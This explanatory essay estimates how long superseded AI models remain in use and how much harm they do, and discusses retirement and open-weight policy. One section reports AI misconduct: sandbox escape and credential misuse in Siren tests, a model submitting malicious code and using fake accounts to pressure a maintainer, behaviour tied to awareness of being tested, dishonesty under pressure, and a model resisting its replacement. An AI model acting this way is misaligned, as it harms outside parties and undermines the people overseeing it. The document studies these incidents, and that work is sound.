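The sum includes the models that are still running. Standard estimators of α ignore censoring, so they have to be modified for data like these, as *Nelson-Aalen kernel estimator to the tail index of right censored Pareto-type data* (2025) explains.

A short record can't settle much, as the five invented models from the first section show. Three ended at 6, 12 and 18 months, and two were still running at 9 and 30. If 6 months is the shortest possible life, the natural logarithms of the five durations, each divided by 6, add up to 3.81. Dividing the three endings by that sum gives a Pareto exponent of α = 3/3.81 = 0.79. An exponential that also starts at 6 months has a hazard of 6.7 percent a month, which is three endings divided by the 45 months the models ran in total after their first 6.

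*On fitting power laws to ecological data* (2007) recommends comparing such fits by their Akaike weights, which are shares that add up to 1, calculated from the probability of the data under each curve with a penalty for extra parameters. Here the Pareto curve gets 0.56 and the exponential 0.44, so the two fit the record almost equally well. But for the model that has reached 30 months, the exponential gives a median remaining life of 10 months and the Pareto curve gives 42.

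Larger samples help less than one might hope. The standard work on the subject is by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. They recommend three steps:

1. Estimate the exponent and the point at which the power law begins.
2. Generate artificial data from the fitted curve and check whether the real data lie unusually far from it. They reject the power law if no more than a tenth of the artificial sets fit as badly.
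3. Compare the power law with rival curves by the ratio of their likelihoods, and check whether the difference could be due to chance.

Many researchers had instead plotted their data on logarithmic axes and looked for a straight line. Clauset and colleagues showed that samples of 100 values from a log-normal or an exponential distribution can look almost as straight on such a plot as a sample from a true power law. With samples of that size, their own test in the second step usually failed to reject the power law for any of the three distributions.

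They then tested 24 real data sets that others had proposed as power laws, including the sizes of cities, wars and earthquakes. Seventeen were consistent with a power law, but they could rule out a log-normal for only one of the 24. The only convincing power law was the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. When the data don't show which curve fits better, they advise looking for a mechanism that would favour one of them.

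Telling a Pareto curve from a log-normal would be very hard with 28 Claude versions, or even with the 141 versions in the larger study of retirements. A forecaster looking only a few months ahead can use either, because two curves that fit equally well usually give similar answers near the data. Clauset and colleagues warn that far beyond the data, conclusions from different curves can "differ enormously".

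A more practical test is to hold back part of the record. The forecaster fits each curve using only what was known by, say, the end of 2024. Each curve then gives a probability of surviving 2025 for every model in use on that date. The best curve is the one that gave the highest probabilities to what happened. The record should be split by date because, if models were withheld at random, the curves would be fitted partly to events in 2025.

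### A mixture that looks like a Lindy effect

An invented example shows what this test can miss. Suppose that 80 percent of a model's deployments are experiments, which end at a rate of 0.20 a month, and 20 percent are permanent services, which end at a rate of 0.02 a month. The survival curve is

S(t) = 0.8 × e^(−0.20t) + 0.2 × e^(−0.02t)

The hazard at any age is the average of the two rates, weighted by how many deployments of each kind are left.

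| Age in months | Still running | Hazard per month | Permanent services among those left | Median remaining life | Lindy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.164 | 20% | 5 months | 0 |
| 12 | 0.23 | 0.077 | 68% | 17 months | 12 months |
| 24 | 0.13 | 0.029 | 95% | 32 months | 24 months |
| 36 | 0.10 | 0.021 | 99% | 34 months | 36 months |
| 60 | 0.06 | 0.020 | nearly 100% | 35 months | 60 months |

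For about two years, the pattern looks like a Lindy effect, with the hazard falling steeply and the median remaining life rising faster than age. By then almost all the experiments have ended, and the curve becomes exponential. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) notes that in any mixture of two constant rates, the hazard falls towards the lower one. The median remaining life therefore stays near 35 months, so the Lindy estimate is almost exactly right at three years but far too high at five.

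A forecaster with two years of data could easily miss the coming change. A constant hazard is plainly wrong, since 77 percent of deployments end in the first year and 43 percent of the remainder in the second. But the other three curves can all be made to pass exactly through the one-year and two-year values. (The Weibull shape is then 0.47 and the Pareto α is 0.82.) They give these forecasts:

| Age | True share still running | Weibull | Log-normal | Pareto |
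|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9.8% | 8.5% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 5 years | 6.0% | 4.3% | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| 10 years | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 20 years | 0.16% | 0.24% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

The differences at three years are small. In a record of 1,000 deployments, chance alone would typically move the three-year figure by 0.9 percentage points, as much as the gap between the Weibull and Pareto forecasts. With enough data, a test on the third, fourth and fifth years would select the Pareto curve, which is the closest of the three up to that point but the worst at ten years and twelve times too high at twenty. Held-out data can show which curve is most accurate over the held-out period, but not how long it will stay accurate after that.

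### Forecasting a two-year-old open-weight model

Suppose an open-weight chat model is two years old and the forecaster knows nothing else about it. Gott's rule gives a median remaining life of two years. The 50 percent range runs from a third to three times the model's age, or 8 months to 6 years. The 95 percent range runs from 19 days to 78 years.

The upper limit is about as long as computers have been able to store their own programs, and it should not be taken literally. Ord advises caution with such extreme percentiles, because a Lindy effect may hold only over a limited range of ages. Gott forecast in 1993 that the journal *Nature*, then 123 years old, would last between 3.15 and 4,800 more years, and Caves makes the related complaint that anyone could give a range that wide and be right.

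Knowing the survival curve would narrow the range. For a two-year-old deployment in the invented mixture, the 95 percent range is about 4 weeks to 15 years. The 50 percent range is 12 months to 5½ years, not much narrower than Gott's.

The chance that the model will still be in use on a particular date is more helpful for practical decisions than the full range. The table compares Gott's rule with a constant hazard that has the same two-year median.

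| Still in use after another | Gott's rule | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 71% |
| 3 years | 40% | 35% |
| 5 years | 29% | 18% |
| 10 years | 17% | 3% |

Suppose a company can pay $10,000 to keep a filter running for another year, and the filter would prevent $50,000 of harm if people were still using the old model. The filter is worth paying for if the chance that people are still using the model is above 20 percent. In both columns, the chance is far higher than that. Even if the true median were six months, the chance would be 25 percent under a constant hazard. The forecast is good enough for this decision despite its very wide range, and the company can decide again next year with better information.

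The value of a ten-year contract to maintain the filter, however, depends heavily on the later years, where the two columns differ by a factor of about five and there are no records to show which is closer. A ten-year forecast for a two-year-old model extends the curve to age twelve, but the data cover less than three and a half years, the age of Llama 2, one of the first widely used open-weight chat models. BERT has been in use for eight years, but mostly for searching and sorting text, and models may stay in use longer for that than for chat.

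The Lindy estimate can support a low-stakes decision that someone will review each year, but not a long commitment. It also depends on a median that is assumed rather than measured from the lifespans of such models. Caves argues that observing how something is doing usually improves a forecast more than refining the initial assumptions. For an open-weight model, a year of data on whether use is falling or steady, from machines that researchers can observe, would probably improve the forecast more than knowing the model's exact age.

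### Announced dates and the moment of asking

If a hosted model has an announced retirement date, the forecaster should use that date instead of the forecast from the curve, with a small allowance for postponement, since Google has moved such dates by months. If the weights are public, copies running elsewhere need a separate forecast.

The lack of a retirement announcement also helps in estimating a model's remaining life. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and in early December 2026 it had not announced a retirement date for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was 14 months old. If the company keeps its promise, the model will stay in service until at least early February. Based only on the average hazard for Claude versions of that age, about 30 percent a month, its chance of lasting that long would have been about even.

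Just after a model's successor appears, people often ask how much longer the model will last. Gott's rule doesn't apply then because the moment isn't random, which is also why he excludes predicting the length of a marriage at the wedding. If the model's age is measured from when it was superseded, the age is zero and so is the Lindy estimate. If it is measured from release, the estimate depends on how quickly the developer produced a successor. Mistral 7B v0.2 was five months old when v0.3 came out, so the Lindy estimate was five more months, but Mistral kept it in service for another ten. If Mistral had taken a year to release v0.3, the estimate would have been a year, even if customers had behaved the same way.

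A better approach is to draw a separate survival curve from how long earlier models stayed in use after their successors arrived. Age at supersession can then be one of the traits used to select comparable models. People also ask how long a model will remain in use after a deprecation notice or the discovery of a flaw, and each of these events calls for its own curve, measured from the date of the event.

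### Testing the method on the past

In a back-test, a researcher applies the method to the data available at a past date and compares the forecasts with what happened next. Hugging Face's weekly download records, which Longpre and colleagues used, go back far enough to do this for open-weight models. A researcher could list every model with more than 10,000 downloads in May 2023, then use only data from before 1 June 2023 to forecast the chance that each would still exceed 10,000 monthly downloads in June 2024 and June 2025.

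Fixed dates make scoring simple because we already know whether each model passed the threshold in June 2025. Many of the models would still be in use today, so nobody could measure the error in a forecast of their full lifespan.

The researcher has to recreate what was known at the time, which can be difficult. A list of models that are popular now would leave out those that have since lost popularity, and Hugging Face's records omit pages that their owners have deleted. The site doesn't publish past daily totals, so Bhandari and colleagues had to start recording their own in September 2024. They also left out GPT-2 and the BERT models, which are years older than their Hugging Face pages.

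The fifteen Google products in *Predicting Google closures* allow a small test of the Lindy estimate. Under Gott's rule, a product's chance of surviving another five years is its age divided by its age plus five. The usual score for yes-or-no forecasts is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Of the last two rows below, the first applies Gott's rule, using approximate launch or purchase dates, and the second applies the average closure rate of all 350 Google products.

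| Forecast made in 2013 | Expected survivors out of 15 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Every product survives | 15 | 0.07 |
| Gwern's guesses | 12.3 | 0.07 |
| Gwern's statistical model | 11.4 | 0.08 |
| Same constant hazard for every product | 9.8 | 0.14 |
| Gott's rule | about 8 | 0.18 |

Fourteen of the fifteen products survived to March 2018, so Gott's rule did worst. Most of the products were famous, which puts any method that ignores popularity at a disadvantage. The rule was better at ranking the products than at estimating their chances. It gave the lowest chance of survival to Project Glass, about 17 percent, and the next lowest to Google+, about 26 percent. Glass was the one product that had closed by March 2018, and Google+ closed in 2019. Two closures are little evidence, but they suggest that age can help identify the most vulnerable products even when the Lindy estimate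 gives the wrong probabilities.

Hosted models give a similar result for the probabilities. Of the 29 versions that lasted at least 16 months, four reached 32 months. Gott's rule gives each version an even chance of doing so, which produces a Brier score of 0.25. A 25 percent chance would have scored 0.13, where lower is better. This is only a partial back-test because it leaves out versions that had no shutdown date.

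Forecasters should score a range on both how often it contains the outcome and how wide it is. Gott's 95 percent range contains the outcome very often, but it is very wide. Forecasters should therefore compare it with ranges from simpler methods, such as assuming a constant hazard, and prefer the narrower range if both contain the outcome about equally often.

Testing a method from one starting date is also not enough, because a hundred forecasts from that date can all succeed or fail for the same reason. For example, OpenAI has shut down a dozen models on a single day, and one wave of new models may have displaced several years' worth of older ones used in science. Repeating the test from several dates, before and after such events, would show whether the method works in general or succeeded once by luck.

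## What harm superseded models can do

A forecast of how long copies of a model will run becomes a forecast of harm once we know how many copies there are and how much harm each one does. For N copies at release, the expected harm is

H = N × Σ S(t) × h(t)

The sum runs over all future months or years. S(t) is the survival function, and h(t) is how much more harm one copy does in period t than a newer model would in its place. For copies that have already reached age a, N is the number running now and S(t)/S(a) replaces S(t).

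### How much the tail adds

Suppose a copy is one year old and has an even chance of lasting another year. Under the Lindy curve with α = 1, its chance of lasting x more years is 1/(1 + x). Under an exponential curve with the same median, the chance is 2^(−x). The area under each curve up to a cut-off X years from now is the average time the copy will run before then:

Lindy: ln(1 + X)

Exponential: (1 − 2^(−X))/ln 2

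| Counting up to age | Further years, Lindy | Further years, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

If 1,000 such copies each did $100 of harm a year, the total up to age ten would be about $230,000 under the Lindy curve and $144,000 under the exponential. Up to age thirty, the Lindy total would rise to $340,000, while the exponential total would hardly change.

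Over the next three years, the choice of curve changes total running time by only about a tenth. Between the ages of ten and thirty, the Lindy curve adds 13 months of running time per copy, while the exponential adds about one day. Only one copy in ten reaches age ten under the Lindy curve, but those that do tend to run for many more years. Each further tripling of the cut-off age adds another 13 months under the Lindy curve, so the total has no upper limit.

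The figures above also assume that a copy does the same harm every year. The next table drops that assumption and gives total future harm as a multiple of the harm a copy now does each year.

| Yearly harm per copy | Lindy, to age 10 | Lindy, to age 30 | Exponential, to age 10 or 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Stays the same | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Grows in proportion to age | 9 | 29 | 3.5 |

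If harm per copy halves every year, total harm under the Lindy and exponential curves differs by only 5 percent. If harm per copy grows in proportion to age, the Lindy total up to age thirty is eight times the exponential total. A forecaster should therefore find out whether old copies become more or less harmful before arguing about how heavy the tail is.

### Why harm per copy might rise

An old model's weights never change, but people keep learning about its weaknesses. Once someone publishes a method for getting around its refusals, anyone with a copy of the model can use the method. Developers can train new models to resist known attacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The older models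 on that benchmark will stay as vulnerable as they were unless somebody adds protection around them.

Some flaws come from a model's training data. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports hundreds of known child abuse images in a public dataset that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Cleaning the dataset doesn't change models already trained on it, and anyone who fine-tunes one of those models starts from the affected weights.

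A copy that nobody maintains can also become riskier as its surroundings change. It keeps the access to files and other software that its owner gave it, even if the owner has forgotten about it. Its knowledge stops at its training date, so an answer about tax law that was right in 2024 may be wrong in 2028.

### Why it might fall

People who want to do harm can often do it just as well with a newer model, in which case the old model's survival adds no risk. *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, puts open models several months behind commercial hosted ones and predicts that the gap will narrow. At that pace, someone who insists on running a model privately will usually be able to download a stronger one within about a year.

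Defences also improve, particularly in computer security. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mozilla used successive Claude models throughout the year to find flaws in its Firefox browser. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said each round had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find", though Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. An attacker with an older model would be searching a browser that defenders had already searched with that model and better ones. This doesn't protect people who never install the fixes, such as the owners of unsupported routers.

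Older models are also less capable, which limits the damage they can do, so Anthropic uses them as a fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could be misused to cause serious damage in areas such as cybersecurity, so the company had the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer some requests instead. Pogorelec reported that five months later, Opus 4.8 was still answering the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5.2 blocked, and Opus 5 was answering the biology requests.

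### Abuse imagery from a 2022 image generator

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the clearest case of an old model that continued to cause harm. Two years after its release, it was still the most popular base model among people who make sexual images of children, according to *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) by Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology against child abuse. Most of these offenders used derivatives that individuals or informal groups had trained further on adult sexual images.

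Better image generators existed by then, but they weren't necessarily better for making abuse images. Thorn considers Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk because its training data contained abuse images, as well as both adult sexual images and innocent pictures of children. That gave offenders a reason besides habit to keep using it.

The harm done with the old weights may have grown. Thorn sampled files from offender communities in June 2023 and again later. Photorealistic AI images made up about one percent of the abuse files both times, but the share of AI images that looked photorealistic rose from about 66 to 82.8 percent. Derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained the most popular tool, so some of the increase probably came from better derivatives of the same 2022 model, though other generators may have contributed.

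This makes it hard to assign responsibility for the harm. Thorn thinks more careful training by the original developers would have had limited effect unless the people who made derivatives had been equally careful. After the model was removed from one site, it remained available through re-uploads on Hugging Face. Thorn found no sign that GitHub or Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had taken similar action.

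There is also good evidence that offenders adopt new models quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that analysts found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Several open video generators came out that year, "instantly becoming popular with bad actors". The charity notes that its totals also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, but those factors alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

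Offenders don't adopt every new model, however. *Unveiling AI's Threats to Child Protection* (2025) quotes forum users comparing models, including one who doubted that one version would catch on. *Harm without limits* reports that offenders prefer open models that run on their own computers. Users of some dark-web forums avoid cloud services because they fear that companies could identify them, and some forums ban members who use such services to make abuse imagery. A hosted model can therefore be far better than an old open one and still not replace it for these users.

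Non-consensual fake images of adults are also made with both old and new models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) compared derivatives of Stable Diffusion with derivatives of Flux, a newer open image generator released in August 2024. By the end of that year, the researchers had identified 1,271 Flux derivatives designed to imitate real people and 810 Stable Diffusion ones. About 96 percent of these models targeted women. On Civitai, the Flux derivatives had 721,705 downloads after five months, while the Stable Diffusion ones had 759,049 after about two years. On average, the Flux derivatives were gaining downloads about five times as fast.

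Those totals can't show whether use of the older derivatives was falling. Hawkins and colleagues also selected only models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, which leaves out most of the market. The two groups together had about 1.5 million Civitai downloads, while all the models that users had tagged "Celebrity" had 14.9 million. The number of new celebrity models rose sharply when Flux came out, so some people may have started making fake images because of Flux rather than switching from an older generator.

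Deleting every copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024 would probably have prevented some abuse, because offenders preferred it to other models. Deleting them all now would probably prevent less, since newer open models can produce realistic video as well. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2026 report doesn't rank offenders' models by version, so it is uncertain how many offenders still use the 2022 model.

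### Comparing generations of Claude

The strongest evidence that replacing a model can reduce harm comes from Anthropic's tests in November 2026. The company gave its models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2, according to Pogorelec. Mythos 5 did this about twelve times as often as Mythos 5.2, though it was only five months older.

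O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, described Anthropic's test in more detail two weeks later. Siren places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish its task. It covers 26 kinds of weakened sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, and the models run without the safeguards that customers' versions have, as 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports. The results for misaligned use, meaning use of outside resources without reasonable authorisation, were:

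| Model | Scenarios with misaligned use |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% |
| Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% |

The figures are lower than the earlier ones, possibly because this definition is stricter. The newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. They differed from Mythos 5 mainly in what they did next. Anthropic hasn't established why the newest models improved, but suspects that training them to respect boundaries helped.

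The newer models might also behave better because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic audits that linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2. The figure was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Test awareness was almost the same in Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, although misaligned use fell from 12.7 percent to 1.6 percent or less. That suggests awareness doesn't explain most of the fall, but the comparison is indirect because the audits used different scenarios from Siren.

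Newer models aren't safer in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to say things it knew to be false. Where a successor is riskier, keeping the old model reduces harm, so h(t) in the formula is negative.

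Counting refusals is a poor way to compare the safeguards of model generations, because a filter that wrongly rejects fewer harmless requests will look more permissive even if it stops just as many harmful ones. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, yet Anthropic considers the two models' safeguards equally strong.

Protection around a model can make up for much of the difference in safety between generations. In the Siren tests, clear instructions about the sandbox and its rules reduced attempts to reach outside by 68 to 96 percent. Adding a tool for reporting security gaps and an automatic check on the model's actions cut misaligned use to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models tested. A well-maintained system running Mythos 5 could therefore be safer than a neglected one running its successor. However, the oldest copies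 are probably the least likely to have such protection.

### New models in the gravest incidents of 2026

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved new models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, less than two months after the model's release. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm but calls the incident serious. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

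In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a review that the company began in response. The review found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems.

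Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

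These incidents are a serious objection to treating old models as the main danger, because breaking into a well-defended system takes skill and newer models have more of it. But the incidents don't show that new models are more dangerous per copy in ordinary use. Developers and institutes give the newest models the hardest hacking tasks, often with safeguards switched off, and examine the results closely, while hardly anyone checks what a two-year-old model on a private server is doing.

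Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the UK incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked people in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

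Newer Claude models attacked less often in these replays, but their output also mentioned more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Replacing Mythos 5 with a newer model would reduce the risk of attacks if training explains it, but might make less difference outside the laboratory if awareness does.

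Today's dangerous new models will eventually be old, and although Anthropic can stop serving Mythos 5, nobody could withdraw an open-weight model with similar abilities and behaviour. The limited abilities of today's old open-weight models are therefore not a reliable guide to the risk from future ones.

### Which harms depend most on a long life

Misuse, unintended action and plain error depend on a model's lifespan in different ways. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Unintended action means that a model takes a harmful step nobody asked for. Plain error means that somebody relies on a model's wrong answer or decision.

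The number of surviving copies matters least for misuse, because one person with one copy can produce any number of abusive images or fraudulent messages. The risk depends more on whether people can still obtain the weights and whether a newer model would serve an offender just as well. Continued use of an old model adds the most harm when the model has a flaw that makes it unusually useful for one kind of abuse, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did.

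The risk of unintended action depends on what a model can do and what it can reach. An old chatbot that only produces text can do little harm by itself, but an old agent with access to a company's files and passwords could do much more. The risk lasts as long as the agent keeps that access, and grows if its owner stops updating the protection around it. Even so, the incidents of 2026 suggest that capable new models are more likely to cause the most severe events.

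A long life probably matters most for ordinary errors in neglected systems. A fraudster has a reason to look for a better model, whereas someone who has forgotten which model a program uses does not, and the errors add up with every request. Suppose 10,000 neglected copies each answer 100 questions a month and make one more mistake per thousand answers than their successor would. Together they make 12,000 extra mistakes a year while all of them are in use. If the copies are now one year old and their median remaining life is one year, they will make about 27,600 extra mistakes by age ten under the Lindy curve and 17,300 under the exponential.

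Most of those mistakes would be trivial, and a single break-in could do more harm than all of them combined. The error rate is also invented. The closest real example in the evidence on hosted models is the dog-breed program that answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was shut down. Its owner could have discovered the fault by checking whether the model still existed. An old open-weight model that gives outdated medical or legal advice would keep running normally, so its owner would have to check its answers to find the fault.

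## Rules and practices for old models

A rule for old models can reduce harm by shortening the time they stay in use, which changes S(t) in the harm formula, or by lowering the harm each copy does, which changes h(t). Some measures improve one but make the other worse.

### Retiring hosted models

A fixed retirement date is the surest way to limit a hosted model's life, because S(t) drops to zero on that day, which removes any heavy tail. Microsoft's 18-month terms work this way. Anthropic publishes only the earliest date on which it might retire each active model, which protects customers but sets no upper limit on the model's life. The earliest date for Claude Mythos 5, which did far worse than Mythos 5.2 in the company's sandbox tests, is 9 June 2027.

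Retiring a model also causes harm by breaking programs that use it. A check of Kim's data found breakage in 63 percent of genuine migrations made after an Anthropic model was shut down, compared with 29 percent for Google's models and 19 percent for OpenAI's. In about 8 percent of all genuine migrations, the program had hidden the failure. One project's AI analysis had been failing this way for weeks.

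Longer notice might prevent some of this, although the evidence comes mostly from one unusual service. It extends a model's life only if the provider delays the shutdown to give that notice. A provider that announced a firm shutdown date on release day would give the longest possible notice without extending the model's life. Kim also recommends putting warnings in the model's responses to programs. Emails go to whoever opened the account, who may be a contractor, and several programmers learned of a retirement only from an error message.

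### Keeping the weights without serving the model

The safety case for retirement is that most customers move to a newer, usually safer model from the same provider. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists several downsides. Some users value a particular model's character, researchers lose the chance to compare old models with new ones, and, most speculatively, models might have welfare that retirement affects. It also lists the risk that a model will misbehave to avoid being replaced. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement, mostly by ethical means, but sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it no other option. These results are a reason for companies to retire models carefully, but they are weak evidence that retirement is dangerous in practice.

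Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, but does not promise to act on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called these steps excellent and beyond anything other AI companies were doing, but also wanted some form of continued access to the models.

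Storing weights costs little and does no harm unless somebody steals them. The main expense is serving models, and Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Claude Opus 3 is the only model Anthropic has kept available after a full retirement, and it has not committed to doing the same for others.

Access on request, as with Opus 3, seems a better compromise for research than continued general service. It would let scientists rerun experiments that a shutdown would make impossible. It would also end forgotten deployments, because anyone who has to apply for a model knows they are using it.

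### Open-weight models after release

Removing an open-weight model from hosting sites prevents some new copies but leaves existing ones running. In the earlier invented mixture of experiments and permanent services, the average deployment lasts 14 months. If people had been starting new deployments at a steady rate for years, and every site then deleted the model with no re-uploads, the number running would fall to 59 percent of its old level after one year and 44 percent after two. If re-uploads replaced half the lost downloads, it would fall to 79 percent after one year.

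Finding all the copies is difficult too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. Tracing which models descend from which across a whole site would take millions of comparisons, and compression, fine-tuning or merging can erase the hidden marks that identify a model. Removal is therefore most useful early, while few people have a copy, and against a model that is unusually good for one kind of abuse.

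A security advisory, like a corrected version, lowers the harm per copy only if the owner acts on it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes shared systems for early warning and incident response. Nobody seems to have measured how many owners of open-weight models respond to a warning. The closest evidence is that 3 to 6 percent of tool servers upgraded in a month. Attackers can also learn from an advisory what to try, so it could do more harm than good if most copies are on neglected machines.

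A compatible successor gives people one less reason to stay with the old model. If a new image generator accepted old adapters, or a new embedding model produced numbers comparable with the old ones, users could keep the collections they built for the old version. Kim's results suggest this might not speed up switching much, since the projects with the most work to do switched no later than the others. But those programmers were facing a shutdown. Where the old model keeps working, even a little work may put people off switching.

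### Testing a model that nobody can recall

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, then returned to the previous version after outside testers found the problem. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month according to Casper and colleagues.

A rule that allowed only models a developer could recall would end open release, which would be a serious loss. Some research on how models work requires their weights. Hospitals and others with sensitive data can run an open model on their own premises, and people can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Defenders can study the same model that attackers use. Released weights can stay available indefinitely, which creates legacy-model risk but also means that a scientist could repeat an experiment ten years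 later. Tse and colleagues quote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. Their framework comes from the advisory group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Z.AI releases open-weight models and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the benefits are real.

The framework instead recommends that developers test for the worst case before release by fine-tuning the model as an attacker would and measuring what it can then do. They should set the danger threshold lower than for a hosted model and compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere. Depending on the risk, they would then release the weights, restrict or stage the release, or suspend it.

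Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI opened wider access and an API, and it published the weights only after completing safety evaluations. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) had recommended a similar order, in which developers release the weights only after a restricted version has been in use for long enough without substantial harm. Because a developer can change its mind only before the weights are public, a staged release can catch a flaw that appears within months but not an attack invented three years later.

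Safeguards built into a model's weights can last as long as the model does. The most promising is removing dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. Casper and colleagues describe filtering that greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and one method used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training. But filtering was ineffective when OpenAI researchers tried it on gpt-oss, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody puts in its prompt. Making a trained model forget dangerous material is even less reliable, since fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone some of the best methods.

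Few developers reported such work in 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten popular families of language models and six image or video generators. Only the gpt-oss documentation reported tests of tampering, and none of the sixteen mentioned staged release or training to resist tampering, though developers may have done more than they reported. These precautions matter more as open models catch up with closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests before release, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons.

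### European rules for models already on the market

The EU's AI Act gives older products extra time to comply or exempts them. Providers of general-purpose models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The European AI Office will start supervising those models that month, a year later than newer ones, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025).

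By August 2027, developers will have retired most hosted models from before the cut-off. Anthropic has already retired all of its own. The deadline will therefore matter mainly for open-weight models, such as older versions of Llama and Mistral. Their developers can publish missing documents but can't change the copies people already have.

High-risk systems, such as those for remote biometric identification, get a more lasting exemption. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. A system on the market before the relevant date has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that has sold one unit by then can keep selling identical ones with no additional obligations. Systems intended for public authorities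 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

This exemption spares companies from withdrawing working systems, but it also gives them a reason to leave an old model in place, because replacing it with a safer one could count as a significant change and trigger all the new requirements at once. The rule may keep old models in use longer without making them any safer. Approving planned changes in advance, as the FDA now does for medical devices, would reduce that incentive.

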